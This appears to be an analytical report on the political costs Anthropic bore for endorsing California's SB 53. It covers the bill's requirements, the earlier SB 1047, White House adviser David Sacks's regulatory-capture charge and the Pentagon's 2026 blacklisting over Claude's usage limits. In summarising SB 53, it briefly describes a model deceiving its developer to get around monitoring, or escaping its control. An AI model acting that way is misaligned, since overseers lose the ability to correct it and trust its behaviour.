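# Political costs for AI companies that support safety regulation

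## What supporting AI regulation means and how a company can be made to pay for it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their executives have often said that governments should regulate AI, but most of these companies have opposed the particular laws that American states proposed, or belonged to trade associations that opposed them. The Nation (August 2024) summed up the attitude as a wish for regulation, "but just not this regulation".

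The main exception is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September 2025 it endorsed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a California bill on the safety of frontier AI, while industry associations were still opposing it. Over the following year White House officials attacked the company, the Defense Department blacklisted it, it faced export restrictions, and donors hostile to AI regulation put large sums into elections. A political cost is a loss that officials, parties or political donors impose on a company, or threaten to impose, because of its positions. People disagree about whether all of these losses count, since Anthropic had other disputes with the administration at the same time.

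In this report, a company supports regulation when it publicly backs a binding rule that its main competitors or trade associations oppose. A general call for regulation doesn't count, because it commits the company to nothing. Under this definition, the rule's requirements matter a good deal.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, sorts companies into two tiers (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

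Each large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, and how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's control. The legislature listed the topics a framework must cover and let companies set their own standards. A developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Large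 developers must also publish a risk summary with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and three of its four categories apply only once someone has been harmed, as when a theft of model weights leads to a death. The fourth covers a model that, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

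The whistleblower rules also apply to every frontier developer. A company may not silence or punish an employee who works on these risks and reports a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Under SB 53 as signed, a large frontier developer pays up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* gave a range of $10,000 to $10 million, which appears to come from an earlier draft. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million among the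 changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's two letters

SB 53 was a second attempt at regulation after SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, that the legislature passed in August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions. SB 53 mostly regulates disclosure, while SB 1047 would also have regulated conduct. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the release of a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have required yearly outside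 audits from 2026, incident reports within 72 hours, and identity checks by operators of large computing clusters on customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

The penalties were also much larger. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, before any damages.

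The bill drew criticism from both industry and members of Congress. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) quotes a letter in which Google claimed that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. It also quotes a letter from Meta and a joint letter from the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American leadership in AI. ThePrint reported that OpenAI wanted regulation to come from the federal government, and Ghaffary (2024) noted that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that substantial problems remained even after amendment.

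Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest models regardless of how they were used, and that it could give the public a false sense of security if smaller models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Anthropic's position changed during that summer. While the bill was going through the Assembly, Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* counted Anthropic among the companies that either lobbied against it or belonged to associations that did, while noting that a member need not share every position its association takes. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill "in its current form". Its main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would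 let the state sue a company for falling short of a required standard before anything had gone wrong. The company argued that nobody knew what good practice was, and that its own safety policy had turned out to contain many ambiguities when staff first applied it to a product launch.

Anthropic proposed instead that each developer write and publish its own protocol. Before a catastrophe, the state would step in only over missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer was liable. The company also asked legislators to drop a planned new regulator (the Frontier Model Division) and the customer checks, to take contractors out of the whistleblower rules, and to lengthen the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. It promised its support only if the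 legislature adopted all the amendments.

The legislature adopted some of the proposed changes. It dropped the Frontier Model Division and, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), restricted the attorney general's civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat. The customer checks and the 72-hour deadline stayed. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this", and that the burden was feasible for companies like Anthropic (Anthropic, 2024). The letter leaned in favour of the bill but did not ask the governor to sign it. This was well short of an endorsement, but it still set Anthropic apart from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

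A year later, SB 53 included much of what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024: a framework whose content the company decides, enforcement aimed at honesty and follow-through, a 15-day deadline, no customer checks, and whistleblower rules that leave out contractors. It left out the liability rule, which the company had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic was hardly the only influence. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, and Wiener built the new bill around its June 2025 report, which dealt with transparency and incident reporting. Legislators then narrowed the bill further to satisfy its opponents. Still, the overlap gives some support to suspicions of regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. The $500 million threshold weakens that suspicion because it exempts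 smaller rivals from most of the law's requirements and all of its civil penalties.

### Why one dissenter matters

Anthropic (2025) announced its endorsement of SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. By then, the formal opponents were associations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and others as opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet as opposed unless amended. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the registered supporters. No frontier developer is listed as an opponent under its own name, and neither are Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the investors most prominent in the campaign against SB 1047. OpenAI did argue publicly for national rules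 instead of state ones. The list may be slightly out of date, because the committee compiled it less than a week after the amendments.

The associations had substantive arguments. The three that wanted amendments wrote that a revenue threshold misses small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and they could cite the governor's own working group in support. They thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies get 60 days to correct a violation before the state could sue.

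An industry benefits from a common front because legislators cannot easily measure what a safety rule will cost developers. The developers hold the figures, so legislators tend to judge the cost by the industry's reaction. When every company objects, even a modest rule can look dangerous to the state's economy. That inference no longer holds once a company that will itself have to comply says it can afford to. Amodei made this argument in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025), saying that Anthropic had tested its models for catastrophic risks "while being a profitable and fast-growing company" and that the other large companies could do the same.

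However, SB 53 cost Anthropic little because it already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, and the same rule could be expensive for a company that did not. In its letter of support, Anthropic argued for the bill by pointing out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had voluntarily adopted similar practices, and warned that without a legal requirement, competition might tempt companies to cut back. If these rivals were already following similar practices, the bill's immediate expense for them was small too. Their stronger reason to resist was probably the precedent, since the bill would show that a state legislature could bind them, and the legislature might ask for more the next year.

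People who want the AI industry to stay united against regulation have a reason to punish companies that support it, and to do so where other companies can see. That motive alone does not show that anyone acted on it in a given case.

### The channels of cost and the problem of cause

A company can pay for its position through five channels:

- Senior officials or party figures attack the company in public, by name.
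- Government agencies cancel its contracts or shut it out of new ones.
- Regulators enforce selectively, opening investigations or applying export rules against one company for things they tolerate in its rivals.
- Investors who fear any of this press the company to change its position, or take their money elsewhere.
- Donors hostile to regulation finance super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, to defeat politicians who support the rules that the company supports.

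Each episode then raises three questions. What did officials, investors or donors do, as opposed to threaten? Did the company's support for regulation cause those actions? What did the company do next?

The hardest part is showing that a company's support for regulation caused the harm it suffered. Suppose a developer endorses a safety bill, refuses a government customer certain uses of its models, argues for tighter controls on chip exports, and employs officials from the previous administration. If an agency then cancels its contract, any of these four could be the reason, as could an ordinary commercial factor such as price. The usual remedy is to compare the company with one that is similar in everything except support for the bill, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and no two are that similar. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported SB 1047 in 2024, but he was also campaigning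 for Donald Trump, so the government's later treatment of him is weak evidence of how it responds to support for regulation.

Other evidence is useful up to a point. Timing is suggestive when an attack comes within days of an endorsement and mentions it, but much less so when a contract is cancelled six months later, after a separate dispute. Stated reasons come from interested parties. The First Amendment bars the government from retaliating against protected speech, so an official who wants to punish a company for its views does better to cite security. A company that has lost business for ordinary reasons looks better if it can blame its principles. Court records are more useful, because judges can order agencies to produce documents and officials to explain themselves under oath. But a court decides whether the government broke the law, and officials can impose a political cost lawfully,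 as when a White House adviser criticises a company on television.

Support for regulation might also worsen a dispute that it did not cause. Officials who already regard a company as an opponent may be less willing to settle a contract dispute that they would have settled with a friendlier supplier. Estimating the endorsement's effect then means asking how much milder the treatment would have been without it. For Anthropic, the best available guide is the treatment of rivals that shared some of its positions but not others.

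## The White House attack on Anthropic after it endorsed SB 53

Trump administration officials were complaining about Anthropic more than three months before the company endorsed SB 53. They first quarreled with it over whether states should have any power to regulate AI.

### The ten-year ban on state laws

In the spring of 2025, Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, came to include a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The White House supported the ban, arguing that fifty sets of state rules would cause chaos and slow the industry. Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against it. Albergotti (2025) reported on 30 May, in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, that the lobbying had angered White House staff who worked on AI. At a recent meeting, officials had also complained that Anthropic was hiring people from the Biden administration. Amodei's prediction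 that AI would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years had also annoyed them. Albergotti, of the news site Semafor, relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

In a June op-ed in the New York Times, Amodei argued against the proposed ban on state AI laws. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he accepted its aim of avoiding a patchwork of inconsistent laws but called it "far too blunt an instrument". The ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a national plan. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision.

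Nearly every Republican senator ended up on Anthropic's side by that margin, so opposing the ban cannot by itself have made the company an enemy of the party. Anthropic's lobbying probably did not decide the outcome. Albergotti had judged in May that the provision faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts whatever the company did.

### From the endorsement to Sacks's post

Anthropic had already opposed a ban on state AI laws, and on 8 September it went further by endorsing a particular one, SB 53. It wrote that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. It also said that the bill's computing threshold might miss some powerful models, that developers should disclose more about their tests, and that regulators should have the power to update the rules. Opponents who feared that SB 53 was only a beginning could point to these proposals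 as some evidence.

Newsom signed the law on 29 September. An essay set off the public attack two weeks later. On 13 October, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, posted "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", the text of a talk he had given in Berkeley. He wrote that he was deeply afraid of where AI was heading, compared the technology to a "real and mysterious creature", and urged AI companies to be open about what they were building.

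David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, answered on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

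Clark called the attack perplexing and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He added that the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* reports that Anthropic's side also asked whether Sacks, who kept saying the country needed federal regulation, had published his own approach to it.

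On 15 October, Lee (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, that Sacks's post sharpened a frustration that had been building for months. Sacks replied the next day that nobody was targeting Anthropic and that the company regularly presented itself as a foe of the administration. Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor whose venture firm has invested in Anthropic, then defended it as "one of the good guys", naming Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as other companies that tried to deploy AI safely. Sacks dismissed him as a funder of dirty tricks against Trump. In the same exchange, reported in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California".

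Amodei responded on 21 October, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed the company's federal work, praised a recent remark by Vice President JD Vance about maximising the benefits of AI and minimising its harms, and defended SB 53. Against the accusation of political bias, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which he said had found Claude less biased than most of its main competitors.

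### Sacks's charge as an argument

Sacks in effect accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to frighten state legislators into passing laws that burden startups more than an established developer. In his account, this leaves Anthropic with fewer competitors, which was its aim all along.

On the first claim, Sacks and Anthropic disagreed less than their language suggests. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an admiring account of Sacks's campaign, quotes him on the All-In podcast in May 2025 accepting that an uncontrollable superintelligence and mass job losses were legitimate worries. He objected that Anthropic hyped them beyond the evidence. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) offers two facts against the idea that the companies made up the danger for commercial reasons. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers,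 most of them academics without ties to the companies, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or higher. And the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also concluded from his own reporting that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

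This makes deliberate invention unlikely, but it doesn't rule out exaggeration. A company can also sincerely want a rule and still profit from it, so the economic half of the charge has to be tested separately from what Amodei believes.

Sacks's claim about the "state regulatory frenzy" is the weakest part of his accusation. States considered about 600 AI bills in 2024, the year before SB 53, and enacted about 100 of them, according to Albergotti's May article. Anthropic's best-known intervention that year was its hesitant letter on SB 1047. Most of the bills had nothing to do with frontier models, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have been principally responsible for them. It did help to keep state laws possible by lobbying against the ban, and it may have helped SB 53 to pass, but those are much smaller contributions than the one Sacks alleged.

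SB 53's most important provision for startups is its revenue threshold. Amodei pointed out that the threshold exempts them from the law's main requirements, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Very few startups train models large enough for the law's remaining duties to apply. A typical AI startup builds a product on someone else's model, so the law imposes no duties on it.

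Amodei also argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. This is less convincing than the argument from the threshold. It shows that Anthropic has no reason to hurt the startups that buy from it, but a regulatory capture strategy would target startups that train competing models or release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

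### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call their standard account of how a company can gain from a costly rule "raising rivals' costs." The rule must cost competitors more than it costs the company, and the competitors must respond by raising prices, serving fewer customers or leaving the market. The company then gains more from higher sales and prices than it spends on compliance.

Much of the cost of complying with SB 53 is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on smaller companies. Suppose, for illustration, that the law costs any large developer $5 million a year. Amodei put Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $7 billion in October 2025, so the cost would be about 0.07 percent of revenue. For a developer with $600 million in revenue, it would be about 0.8 percent. If California had set no revenue threshold, the same cost would have taken 25 percent of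 the revenue of a company with $20 million, and Sacks would have had a strong case.

The law's threshold leaves little support for the theory. Most of the startups Sacks was speaking for pay nothing, so if anything the law tilts competition slightly in their favour. The companies that pay are mainly large ones such as Google, which can spread a fixed cost more thinly than Anthropic can. The cost of writing a safety framework also does not grow with the number of customers, so it gives rivals no reason to raise prices. Rivals that already followed similar practices had done most of their spending before the law.

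Sacks's argument would be strongest for a large developer that disclosed less than Anthropic, or hoped to in future. Anthropic warned in its endorsement that competition could tempt developers to cut back on disclosure. If it does, SB 53 denies rivals a saving that Anthropic, given its reputation, would have found harder to make. Anthropic called this a level playing field, though an economist could fairly call it raising rivals' costs. But these rivals are companies with at least half a billion dollars in revenue, not the startup ecosystem.

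Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, made a different argument the same week, which holds up better because it doesn't depend on a claim about anyone's profits. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, quotes him accusing safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in one state. Amodei noted in his statement that most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so a law passed in Sacramento does reach most of the industry. People can reasonably disagree about whether one state should have that power. Amodei answered that Congress could pass a national standard at any time, and that he had proposed one months earlier.

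Sacks had commercial interests of his own. Michigan Public (2025) reported in December that he had sold holdings in companies including Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with AI ties. He held his post under ethics waivers that Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called a sham. 404 Media observed that many critics of the industry would accept the capture argument if it came from someone other than Sacks and Musk. Sacks's conflict of interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it does mean that neither side was a neutral judge of what would help startups.

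### The objection from the other side

The facts that weaken Sacks's charge also expose Anthropic to the opposite complaint. Because SB 53 burdened the company so little, the endorsement is little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a more burdensome rule. A company that wanted only a reputation for responsibility would have endorsed SB 53 too. Such a reputation has commercial value. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Anthropic's regulatory efforts might help it recruit researchers who care about safety, and Albergotti had made the same observation in May.

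Some of the people most worried about AI criticize Anthropic more strongly. Albergotti's October article cites Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincerely concerned but thought this made the company hypocritical. In his view, Anthropic makes the problem look manageable by building the technology itself, which gives everyone else permission to build it.

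The complaint is fair about compliance costs but overlooks the political risk. By September 2025 Anthropic had good reason to know that White House staff resented its stance on state laws, yet it was the only major developer to endorse SB 53. OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder. If endorsing the bill had carried no political risk, some other company with similar safety practices might have done so, if only for the publicity. The others may have had further reasons to hold back, such as fear of the precedent. Still, the episode is decent evidence that Anthropic would accept some political trouble for the sake of a modest rule. It doesn't show how Anthropic would respond to a demanding one, and the company's record on SB 1047 is mixed.

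The two complaints are also hard to reconcile. A law that only requires what every large developer already does can't hurt competitors much. Someone who holds both views has to say which developers were falling short of Anthropic's practices, and by how much.

### Policy disagreement or punishment

Sacks defended the administration in a post on 16 October. He wrote that the White House had approved Claude a couple of months earlier for use across the government, and that Anthropic should not complain of being targeted when "all we've done is articulate a policy disagreement". Hamid's *OpenAI aligns with Trump while Anthropic fights regulation* has the fullest version of the post.

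On 5 August the government approved Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for its Multiple Award Schedule, a list of products that federal agencies can buy, Axios (2025) reported. Anthropic offered its product to agencies for $1, and FedScoop reported that dozens expressed interest. A month earlier the Defense Department had given Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Both deals came after Anthropic lobbied against the ban on state laws, and the administration could easily have withheld them if it had wanted to punish the company for that lobbying.

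However, the approval is almost worthless as evidence of how the White House responded to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, because it came a month before the endorsement. Anthropic's two main competitors received it on the same day, so it showed ordinary treatment rather than special goodwill. The absence of any later reprisal would support Sacks, and he could point to that too for the rest of 2025.

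The administration seems to have done more than disagree about policy. An adviser who says that a named company is secretly trying to spread "Woke AI" is attacking the company, not just arguing that state rules damage startups, and he does so on behalf of a government that is also its customer. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* listed what an AI company could lose if it falls out of favour, from federal contracts to influence over the rules for its own industry, and a company can recognise these risks without officials mentioning them.

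### Other reasons for the hostility

SB 53 was one item on a long list. Sacks himself mentioned several of the others when he defended his post.

- **Chip exports.** Anthropic wanted tighter limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China, while the administration was loosening some of them. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden official who advised the company, also opposed a deal to send large numbers of chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He had helped to design the Biden rule that the deal replaced.
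- **The 2024 election.** Amodei supported Kamala Harris and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord".
- **Hiring.** Anthropic employed Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, both from the Biden administration. It also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans, and Amodei said that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term.
- **Surveillance.** On 17 September, nine days after the endorsement, Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, reported that the company had turned down requests from contractors who worked with federal law enforcement. Its usage policy ruled out domestic surveillance, which limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration agency ICE could do with Claude. Two senior officials told him that this had deepened hostility within the administration, and that they suspected Anthropic of enforcing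 its policy selectively for political reasons.

Any of these might have brought on an attack without SB 53. The surveillance dispute is the strongest candidate, since it affected the government's daily work and surfaced between the endorsement and Sacks's post. OpenAI's policy barred only "unauthorized monitoring", which seemed to allow lawful surveillance, so Anthropic differed from its closest competitor here too. Anthropic was less isolated on chips, where Amodei cited Republican Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley as sharing his view.

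Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 did not start the feud. Much of the list of grievances was in place by the end of May, and Sacks was already asking on his podcast that month what agenda lay behind Anthropic's warnings. The public attack in October was still explicitly about regulation. Sacks complained of state laws in his first post and named California when he explained what the real issue was. Most likely, Anthropic's stand on state regulation, including its lobbying in May and June as well as its endorsement of SB 53, was the main subject of the attack, and the other grievances help explain how personal and hostile it became. This is hard to test because OpenAI, which had not endorsed SB 53 and escaped similar treatment, had also joined Trump at the White House in January to announce a large data-centre project, and it differed from Anthropic on most of the other items as well.

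### What Anthropic had lost by the end of 2025

The White House attack did Anthropic little measurable financial harm. In his October statement, Amodei could still cite the Defense Department agreement, the $1 offer to federal agencies, and the use of Claude on classified networks and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Albergotti noted in September that in some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top-secret work. He thought Claude's performance protected Anthropic for the time being, but that the company's politics might eventually hurt its government business.

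Anthropic's losses were in access to the White House. *As Anthropic tries to maintain up with OpenAI*, a garbled copy of an October 2025 CNBC article, reports that Amodei was not invited to a White House dinner for technology executives. It gives no date for the dinner, which may have taken place before the endorsement. Axios noted his absence from White House technology events and thought he had ceded ground there to OpenAI. But Amodei said in his statement that he had met Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania and that colleagues had attended White House events on health care and education.

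The dispute also took up management time, and Anthropic lost some dignity. 404 Media read the October statement as an attempt to calm investors and described parts of it as grovelling. The tone was conciliatory. Amodei quoted Vance twice, stressed that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, and said he believed the company and the administration wanted the same thing.

He gave up nothing on substance. In the same statement he defended the endorsement of SB 53 and the opposition to the ban on state laws, and argued that selling American chips to China was a greater danger to American leadership than any state law. Anthropic had already said it preferred a federal standard when it endorsed SB 53, before Sacks attacked, so his repeating that preference was not a concession to the White House. Axios concluded that the company was keeping the positions it had always held while doing damage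 control.

Anthropic followed the same approach in Washington. On 2 December Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security and one of the hires officials had complained about, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on China. His statement was called *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), a title that would have suited a Trump official. Two days later Amodei met administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that they discussed AI policy, export controls and the race against China, and that Amodei still argued for strict controls. A company spokesperson called the talks productive. Anthropic had changed what it emphasised but, as far as the public record shows, it had not changed its view of any law.

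### The charge in 2026

Any truce did not last. In February 2026, after a separate dispute over military uses of Claude, Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to PBS. On 1 March, Sacks again drew attention to the Biden officials who had joined Anthropic, in a post that MRC Free Speech America (2026) said received nearly 60 million views. He left his White House role that month, and in the same week he called Anthropic "a political operation that's willing to get down and dirty", according to Benzinga.

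As a private citizen, Sacks kept making the capture argument, and by August he was directing it at Amodei's call for a federal body that would test frontier models before their release. Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues, and predicted that models would wait in line while China moved ahead. The worry about raising rivals' costs is more serious here than it was with SB 53, because a wait for approval delays every new model, and a company with many lawyers and good contacts at the agency may get through faster than one without them.

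Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tried to design proposals that would slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors, usually by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, mostly sided with Amodei. He granted that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison suits SB 53 better than pre-release testing, since a restaurant can add a dish to its menu without waiting for a permit.

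Distrust of Anthropic's motives extended beyond the right. Noah (2026) wrote in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning New Republic in September, that Trump was a fool to say AI needed no regulation, but that the country should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In November several leading figures in AI safety who want stricter rules than Anthropic does, among them Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed what they called the "MisAnthropic Statement". The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, which is hostile to both Anthropic and the signatories, reports that they accused the company of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

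Conservative commentators were still repeating the original charge that month, after Anthropic's shares had begun trading. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in The Blaze, called the listing the culmination of a years-long campaign to rig the industry's rules. He cited Anthropic's support for chip export controls, its warnings about open-weight models, its hires from the Biden administration and its links to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement some of its early investors came from. He did not mention SB 53. Meanwhile, in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Sacks gives a new warning, that the Democrats who had just won Congress would create a federal department to approve models and use this power to censor opinion.

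On 30 November Amodei published five principles for AI legislation, including mandatory testing by the government or by outside organisations it licensed, with power to block a release. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objected the next day that the outside testers would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The article's claim that Anthropic and its associates control all these institutions goes too far, because shared donors and friendships do not amount to control. But it is reasonable to ask who would license and pay the testers. Those questions don't arise under SB 53, which lets a developer release a model without outside testing or permission.

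## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and how far it concerned regulation

The federal ban on Anthropic began with a dispute over one clause in a military contract, which was unrelated to SB 53 or any other AI law. But the administration that imposed the ban had complained about Anthropic's politics for most of a year, and it did much more than cancel the contract. Two federal courts have since examined its reasons and reached different conclusions.

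### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the two lawsuits, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, also used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department awarded the company the two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to help bring AI into the department's work.

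Anthropic requires its customers to accept a usage policy. The military's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude on military systems and had no technical way to enforce the policy there.

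In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, Amodei argued about these two by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law never anticipated, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

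The department held that the government decides how to use its weapons and software within the law, and that a supplier has no say. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services. The demand therefore applied to all AI suppliers, whatever they thought about regulation.

By then the dispute was becoming public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on democracies' use of AI, especially for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he repeated the argument in a New York Times interview on 12 February. Hegseth said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

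Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier as a security danger, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms.

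### The ban of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. He gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

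A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin called this a secondary boycott, because it punished Anthropic by threatening the companies that dealt with it. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a cloud company with a navy contract from renting servers to Anthropic, even for civilian work.

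Agencies with no part in the military dispute began complying within hours. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, said it "stands with the President" and suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its service for giving agencies access to AI. State Department officials were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the Treasury ended its use the following week, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise it.

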